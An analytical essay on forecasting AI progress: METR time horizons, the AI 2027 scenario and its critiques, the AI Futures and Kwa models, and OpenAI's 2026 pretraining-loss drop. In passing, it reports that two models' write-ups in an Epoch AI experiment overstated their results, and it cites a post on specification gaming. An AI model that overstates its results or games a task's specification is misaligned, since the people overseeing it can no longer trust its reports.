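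The widest gap between test results and real work appears in the AI companies' own data. In November 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well their models do the tasks that employees give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with the time horizons that the same models' ECI scores would imply on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the observed horizons work out at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and the implied horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

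Some of that gap may come from requests that nobody could have carried out. If more than a fifth of employees' tasks are impossible, whatever their length, no model can reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, is far ahead.

For forecasting, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the horizon on real work would trail METR's trend by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did, though four months is a short period to judge from.

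However, Cotra mentions agents that did better than their measured horizons suggested. They wrote a web browser and a C compiler to very exact specifications, work that would take people weeks or months. A single number of hours seems too low for some kinds of work and far too high for others.

A model could also get a longer time horizon partly by using more computation. METR gives agents a token limit and checks that it was large enough, but acknowledges that the time horizon doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend. It has proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people become better value than the agent.

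METR tried this measure on the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a further 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but METR put their horizons at no more than about $3,000, after spending over $10,000 on the runs. The agents were cost-effective at small budgets but stopped finding ideas that worked as spending increased. One contest isn't enough to show a trend, and METR would like to repeat the measurement on other problems.

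### Extending a line of unknown cause

METR favors an exponential curve because, in 2025, it fitted the data since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. Growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without such a sign, small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to name a ceiling, although there may still be one.

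Supporters of extrapolation can add that forecasts based on theories about the trend's cause have not always done better. Before August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Those arguments implied that the time horizon might reach 8 hours by the time GPT-5 came out, but it was between two and four hours, depending on the version of the tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, with a doubling time of about 135 days, but had involved no very large jumps. The longest measured horizon passed 8 hours about six months later.

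Critics of the extrapolation reply that forecasters can't tell in advance when a trend will change if they don't know the mechanism behind it. The disagreement matters most for long forecasts. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so a one-hour time horizon must double about 7.4 times to reach it. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2029 if it doubled every seven months, in the autumn of 2027 if it doubled every four months, and around the end of 2026 if it doubled every 89 days. To choose among these dates, a forecaster has to know why growth sped up and whether the cause will last.

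One proposed explanation treats a long task as a series of steps, where failing any step means failing the task. A model with a 2% chance of failing each step completes about half of all 34-step tasks. At 1%, it completes about half of all 69-step tasks. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the horizon, and steady exponential growth in the horizon means that the failure rate keeps falling by the same proportion. This might happen because companies train on increasing amounts of relevant data. If so, the horizon should grow more slowly when companies can no longer scale up data and compute as fast, and progress on software tasks should carry over only weakly to fields with little training data.

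The step model predicts that, with a constant chance of failure per step, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's original data reasonably well, but it fits the recent record holders worse. It implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 hours for Mythos Preview, but the measured figures are 1.2 and 3.1 hours. Recent models fail more short tasks and complete more very long ones than a constant failure rate predicts. Tasks probably differ in how hard their steps are, which would fit GPT-5's pattern of always passing some tasks and always failing others.

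A second explanation, which applies only to the faster growth since 2024, is that reinforcement learning grew rapidly in its early stages. Josh You and Ord both expected that rapid growth to end soon. The doubling time should then return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, with time horizons remaining permanently above the old trend. METR's measurements up to April 2026 show no sign of this slowdown, but their ranges are wide enough that it could have begun.

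If AI speeds up AI research, the line should bend upwards instead. A METR investigation, much of it redacted, found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason why the faster pace was continuing. The published measurement was Anthropic's version of the ECI, not the time horizon. Capabilities depend on compute as well as methods, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to produce this speedup. Better methods depend on experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Better models could then speed up the work further and shorten each doubling.

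Growth could also accelerate without any change in the pace of research. People who can plan and correct their mistakes can take on projects of almost any length, so an AI with these skills would have no finite horizon. The 2025 paper mentions this only briefly. In the discussion under *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, one author explains that a forecast of accelerating growth would have depended heavily on prior beliefs, such as whether each doubling is 10% or 20% faster than the last.

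The forecast changes a lot depending on whether each doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months at 10% and after 35 months at 20%. But the first four doublings take 24 months at 10% and 21 months at 20%, compared with 28 months if every doubling takes seven. METR's range for a single recent model is wider than those differences.

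## The AI 2027 scenario and the model behind it

The best-known forecast with shrinking doubling times is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. It tells a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence and includes technical appendices, one of which describes a computer model that extends METR's trend. The organisation has since replaced that model with a much more detailed one. The records of the two models give some evidence on whether added detail makes a forecast better than a line on a chart.

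### The story and the April 2025 forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the project. In 2021 he published a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't notice the forecast's date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". His co-authors on AI 2027 included Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's text.

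The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. During 2025, AI agents impress people but often bungle their tasks, and OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. AI takes over much of the company's coding in early 2026, and China's government combines the country's AI projects in mid-2026. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Humanity survives in one of the story's two endings.

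AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that when AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By AGI they mean an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They never said that 2027 was a safe bet. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team tried to choose the most likely course for the large questions, such as timing and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely.

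The model behind the story forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that could replace a company's coding staff even if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. One version of the model started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland set the horizon that a superhuman coder would need at ten years, and another co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, set it at six weeks. In roughly 40% of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. All the simulations also assumed that AI would speed up AI research.

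AI 2027 favored a second version, which started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. It then added estimates of how long AI would take to acquire the remaining skills. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) objects most strongly to the shrinking doublings. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a 10% reduction each time, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever it was at the start. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The table shows how long a ten-year horizon would then take, counting 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out any speed-up from AI doing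 research:

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

When each doubling takes less time than the last, lowering the starting point by a factor of 60 billion delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by only eight months. The test is a little unfair, since nobody who had measured a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would have kept the same doubling time. In the full simulation, the change also moved the median to 2035, because many of the runs didn't use this curve. But in the runs that did, the 10% figure largely determined the date, and the original model included no uncertainty in that figure.

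The data were not enough to choose between curves. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable constants, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves with plausible arguments behind them predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

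The model also had faults in its execution. The appendix showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The code did not use this fit. It used each forecaster's own range instead, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. When titotal projected the assumed research speed-up backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of how much AI had helped researchers was between 3% and 30%.

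Kokotajlo and Lifland replied under the critique, accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal $500. They withdrew one argument for shrinking doubling times and agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical results. But they defended the general approach and called their model the "least bad" one available. They argued that a forecaster has to include important effects that nobody has measured yet, and may adjust a fitted curve by judgement. They also thought shrinking doubling times were more plausible for very long tasks, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

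*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely curves should match past data, and finds titotal's standard too strict in places. Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who first wrote that the critique would not change their medians much, edited their reply to say that it might. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

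METR's later measurements allow a rough check of the curves. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, and again leaving out any speed-up from AI, they give these 80% horizons in minutes:

| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 37 | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 45 | 82 | 95 | 70 |
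| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 54 | 111 | 141 | 186 |

The forecasters' 4.5 months did better than METR's long-run rate for all three models. That advantage came from one number, the decision to trust recent growth, and anyone with a ruler could have made the same decision. The shrinking doublings were closer for two of the models and further off for the other, so a year of data hardly tests them. (METR also changed its tasks in January 2026, which made recent models look stronger. On the old tasks, the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected.)

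### How the AI Futures Model works

The replacement came out in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation of a leading AI company. The simulation starts from projections of the company's compute and number of researchers. The researchers use some of the compute for experiments that produce better methods, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better methods and more training compute both raise the company's effective compute.

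The model then uses METR's data to convert effective compute into a time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon requires effective compute to grow by a certain factor, and one parameter sets whether later doublings need a smaller factor. The forecaster also chooses the horizon at which an AI counts as an Automated Coder, which means that a company with that AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

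AI can do part of the coding well before that point. This adds research labour, so methods improve faster, effective compute grows faster and the horizon lengthens sooner. The feedback is weak at first because the supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run. A program that an AI writes in a minute may still need a week on those chips.

After the Automated Coder arrives, the model tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher in taste, the company no longer needs human researchers. The pace of research then depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce. With median settings and without extra compute or better coding, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, which could lead to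 superintelligence within months.

The program runs many simulations with different settings, and the spread of the results gives the probabilities. AI 2027 acknowledges that only some of the settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

With Lifland's median settings, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. The authors broke down the difference:

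| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Revised settings, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as a limit on research | about 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from slower measured progress. Most of the rest came from correcting the old model, which had in effect assumed that improvements never get harder to find and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder. So the earlier model's forecast was off by several years despite its detail.

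The same December post includes a forecast that uses only two measurements and a target. AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The post gives this method some weight, but less than the model, because no previous industry has kept up such growth. The method nevertheless gave the same month as the 33-parameter model with Lifland's settings.

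### How the dates moved

The authors' medians for AGI moved later through 2025 and then earlier:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo changed his forecast in August 2025 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, who had concluded from progress so far that year that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough. Lifland changed his in November after early results from the new model.

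The reversal in April 2026 was due more to new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised tasks, new measurements of models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and the rapid spread of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. His median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

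A plain extrapolation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, the wait is:

| Doubling time | Three-year horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 68 months | 59 months |
| 4 months | 49 months | 43 months |

The new doubling time shortens the wait far more than the new threshold does. The shortest wait ends in September 2029, over a year later than Kokotajlo's median. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because his forecast assumes that doubling times get shorter. In December he had calculated that constant doubling times would push back his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years.

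In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier, but added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates revenue and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends heavily on the starting value:

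| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | autumn 2027 |

Estimates based on the time horizon, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. They also admitted that they might have chosen settings that confirmed what they already believed, and that Lifland had looked at some results before choosing his own settings. The forecasts are now conditional on companies advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing them down.

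### Grading the predictions

In early 2026 the authors estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Different ways of averaging gave figures from 58% to 84%. The higher figures came from weighting all 15 predictions equally, and 7 of those concerned compute, where the scenario had been more accurate.

Most of the scenario's general descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including unreliable personal assistants and coding agents that saved users hours. But the leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario, and AI helped less with parts of research other than coding.

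In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the project had dropped the older predictions from the comparison. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The predictions for mid-2026 had been less accurate than those for earlier periods. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading companies had not secured themselves against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. The largest error was in how much attention the public paid to AI, at least according to the survey the project had chosen as its measure.

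FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is a partly independent assessment by forecasters who had contributed the most cautious dates to the original appendix. FutureSearch moved its median for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. It found it striking that Claude Mythos Preview, like OpenBrain's model in the story, had become a skilled hacker as a by-product of learning to code, and that Anthropic had restricted access to it. Other matches are looser. FutureSearch compares OpenBrain's sidelining of employees who sympathise with AI safety to the US defence secretary's decision to label all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a judge blocked. The story has so many details that a reader can find resemblances to a wide range of events, and FutureSearch concedes that it cannot measure how many of the details were right.

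### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR tested how much of the AI Futures Model's complexity was necessary by building a smaller one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out time horizons and research taste. It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

Here E is effective compute, H is the value of E at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share f rises. People do the remaining tasks, and the model treats AI's tasks as taking no time. Human labour is therefore 1 / (1 − f) times as productive. This factor is 2 when AI does half of the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. Research output depends on this labour and on compute. It improves the methods, which raises E and so raises f again.

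Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. At the midpoints of his ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. He put current growth at 5-fold a year from methods and 2.6-fold from compute, or 13-fold together. At that constant pace, the increase would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. This simple estimate is within about a year of the full model's median, 2032, presumably because the feedback from automation and the slower growth in compute that Kwa expects after 2029 partly cancel out.

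Kwa made several assumptions that should delay the date, such as that AI never does all of the research and that no doublings shrink. His model still roughly agreed with Lifland's forecast at the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwa took many of his values from other AI forecasting models and from asking colleagues.

The 25 extra parameters of the AI Futures Model let it cover what happens after AI takes over coding, which Kwa's model does not, and helped its developers find the errors behind a five-year change in their forecast. It is much less clear that the parameters make the predicted date more accurate. Kwa found that the setting for shrinking doublings could by itself move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Nostalgebraist had similarly complained that a few inputs decided the answer in Cotra's model. Forecasters also cannot easily test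 the AI Futures Model or Kwa's model against the past, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Both models depend on AI making AI research faster, and the evidence for this is strongest in coding. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa infers from this that coding agents alone make individual researchers there more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This growth rate is rough because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a different kind of average. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

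OpenAI counts experiments instead of code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI's researchers were using its coding agent more by then, but they also had more compute, so it's impossible to tell from the count how much of the increase AI caused.

Results on whole research tasks are more mixed. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that the best score on PostTrainBench, where agents post-train other models, rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in about six months. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image network as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

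In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, and they had prior knowledge of the human method. In another experiment, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

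Coding could still speed up greatly despite these failures, but they limit how much that would speed up research. If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI reduces that to nothing, Kwa's formula gives a research speed-up of only 1.67 times. Larger gains require AI to choose and interpret experiments well. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary, unpublished results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI could also measure the gain from each proposed training method, but the models it tested still fell far short.

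## The fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI reported in 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki provided new evidence about the speed of AI research by publishing the pretraining losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. The losses had barely changed for three years and then dropped steeply. Forecasters with deep technical knowledge of such models disagreed about what had caused the drop, how long it would last and what it would lead to.

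### The published curve

OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. It had used the same kind of text to forecast GPT-4's loss. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes, quotes members of the team that built that model as saying they prefer this code because they know it isn't on the internet, so a model can't get a low loss by having memorised it. They joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

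According to overfeed.news, Pachocki's post gives the following landmarks. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Landmark | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
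| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times. The steep line covers only nine months, so a few models determine its slope.

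### Why a scaling law predicts a slowdown

Under a standard scaling law, progress at a steady pace makes the loss fall more slowly each year. Take the formula L = E + kC^(−a), where C is effective compute, E is the floor, and k and a are positive constants. The removable part of the loss is R = kC^(−a). If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, then a year later the removable part is

k(gC)^(−a) = g^(−a) × R

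Each year R is multiplied by g^(−a), which is less than 1. The first year's drop in loss is therefore (1 − g^(−a)) × R, and each later drop is g^(−a) times the one before. With an invented floor of 0.5, an exponent of 0.1 and tenfold annual growth, a company starting at GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would lower it by 0.084, 0.067 and 0.053 in the first three years.

For the drops to get larger, effective compute has to grow much faster than before. With the same invented constants, a drop of 0.022 from GPT-4's level takes 1.7 times more effective compute, while a drop of 0.156 from a loss of 0.90 takes about 140 times more. Other constants would change both figures a lot, but the second would still be much larger.

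The slow stretch is therefore as odd as the fast one. In Crox's comparison, effective compute across the field grew about 10.7-fold a year, so 1.7-fold looks far too low and 140-fold far too high. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to Pachocki's post, the loss fell from 0.91 to at most 0.76, an average of about 0.041 a year. With these constants, that requires effective compute to grow roughly 3.4-fold a year.

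A graph with only the first three landmarks would look fairly normal. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in early 2023, then by about 0.15 over roughly the next three and a half years, so the curve flattens as the formula predicts. The models in between are puzzling because they stayed near GPT-4's level for so long.

### What could have caused the drop

Pachocki wrote in a post that he thinks there could be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. Lorica notes that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. AI may already have begun to contribute. If so, the loss should keep falling fast, perhaps faster, because each better model helps researchers build the next one. Other companies with good coding agents should see a similar change.

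The timing counts against AI as the cause of the first part of the drop. The LessWrong commenter gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months. A model released in February or March 2026 therefore used methods that researchers had mostly worked out in 2025, when coding agents were considerably weaker. AI is a more plausible cause of the drop in loss for the models released in the autumn.

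gw prefers a duller explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model nicknamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it had both a stock of untried improvements and more chips than its earlier runs had used. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the improvements together and then carried out several scale-ups in quick succession. The five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another large run.

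gw doesn't claim to know that this is right. The complaint is that METR should have treated it as the null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that any more exciting one has to beat, and that METR's report left it out. It does explain both the flat stretch and the drop, and it explains why Anthropic's curve looks different. In an update, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company with no backlog would show a smaller change.

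A jump in training compute could also have produced the drop without any new ideas. The GPT-4.5 team said that each whole number in the GPT series had meant roughly a hundredfold increase. With the invented constants above, going from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 74 times more effective compute, so one such step would be enough. The graph Raschka asked for, which plots the same losses against training compute, would help distinguish the two explanations. If compute alone caused the drop, all the models would lie on one smooth curve with no kink. If methods improved, the newer models would lie below the curve through the older ones.

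The kink may also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary. If the new tokens are 5% longer on OpenAI's code and the company didn't correct for this, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.861 in GPT-4's units, and the reported losses would miss some real progress before 2026. But the later o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, apparently with the same tokenizer. So the change of tokenizer could hide some progress in 2024, but it can't explain the flat stretch after that or the drop in 2026.

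Toby Ord also suspects an artefact. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and Ord has pointed out that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they might have improved more on this text than on others. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the graph is an artefact. A small sample can easily be harder or easier than typical code, but that would shift every model's loss in much the same way.

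There is some evidence on the second point. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and his estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed loss hardly depended on which one he used. This makes Ord's worry less likely to be correct, although the result comes from other companies' models and doesn't test for a kink in 2026. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

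The explanations lead to different forecasts:

| Cause of the drop | What should happen to OpenAI's loss next | Other evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | It keeps falling fast, possibly faster still | Similar changes at other companies as their agents improve |
| A backlog of improvements | The drop slows once the backlog runs out | A smaller change at companies that had not stalled |
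| A jump in compute | The drop slows until the next jump | No kink when loss is plotted against compute |
| An artefact | It depends on the fault | No kink on other text, or with a corrected tokenizer |

More than one of these explanations may be true. The backlog and the extra compute seem the best explanation for the start of the drop, because AI-assisted research doesn't also explain the flat years. How much AI contributed later in the year is still unclear. This matters for forecasts of 2027, since a backlog can be used only once.

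Anyone who extends the steep line also has to explain why neither the ECI nor METR's similar index shows a break at that time. METR has suggested that OpenAI's models have relied on long outputs to varying degrees, which may explain the lack of a break, but it did so in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

### The parallel dispute over Anthropic

METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the pace was continuing. This finding, which concerned finished models and not pretraining alone, led to much the same argument.

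The main argument for nostalgebraist's explanation, that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI, is arithmetical. The rate of improvement of the best models roughly doubled in 2024. If a separate cause had doubled it again in 2025, the best models would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited AI agents with the first speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough, so nostalgebraist sees no need to credit them with the second.

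This explanation fits the capability scores well, but it doesn't explain the loss as well. According to Techkoll, Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capabilities a great deal and hardly changed the loss. If Anthropic's loss really did fall faster in 2026, something else improved too. METR is unsure how clear that change is, so the objection is not decisive.

Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. METR had argued that a single jump was not the whole explanation. One new version has a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, and it fits the points quite well. Another starts the steeper line ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to use it, and that line is 1.69 times as steep as the old one. dprkay guesses that Anthropic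 was improving about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached METR's figure of two only recently.

METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. dprkay finds this hard to reconcile with how much better Mythos Preview was than Claude Opus 4.7, which seems to require a jump in something. One possible explanation is that Mythos Preview was on the long-run compute trend and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. Outsiders can't check this because METR had to leave out nearly all the relevant data.

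The redrawn graphs also show how easily extrapolation can go wrong. On Anthropic's index, the Opus models were gaining 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models between 27 and 29. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos ones. dprkay thinks Opus may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, which would speed up Opus for a while without improving Anthropic's best model.

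Ordinary causes may also have played a part. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the most important factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that METR redacted and described only as a factor other than AI. The scores also have wide margins of error, and dprkay allows that the apparent change in slope could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

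The measured speed-up also depends on the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's because it contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, since coding is what could feed back into AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the 2024 speed-up was 90% on the ECI but only 40% on METR's time horizon. A twofold speed-up on one index is therefore a rough guide to how much research itself has sped up.

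### Forecasting abilities that nobody can name

Extending OpenAI's curve gives a date for a level of loss. Suppose that the loss stood at 0.76 when Pachocki published. (OpenAI may already have had a model with a lower loss, which would make every date earlier.) It would then reach his range of 0.70 to 0.68 at these times:

| Yearly drop | Basis | Loss reaches 0.70 | Loss reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
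| 0.156 | METR's line since February 2026 | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| 0.041 | Average since GPT-4 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| 0.022 | METR's line before February 2026 | August 2029 | July 2030 |

Changing the slope moves the date by more than two years, and the right slope depends on which explanation is correct. If AI is speeding up the research, the date in the first row may even be too late. If OpenAI has used up a backlog, the date in the second row is probably a better estimate.

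Even with a correct date, forecasters would not know what the model could do. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction of further transformative capabilities in this range. Pachocki adds that he doesn't know what they will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today. He is extrapolating from a short record. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by about 0.15 between GPT-4 and a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. Another drop of 0.06 to 0.08 could well bring something of similar importance.

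As far as the published record shows, Yudkowsky was right to reply that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score came closest, but it covered one test and relied on smaller models that could already solve some of the problems. Nobody is known to have written in 2023 that a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code would be enough for research mathematics. The GPT-4.5 team similarly said that test loss is predictable, and that a lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

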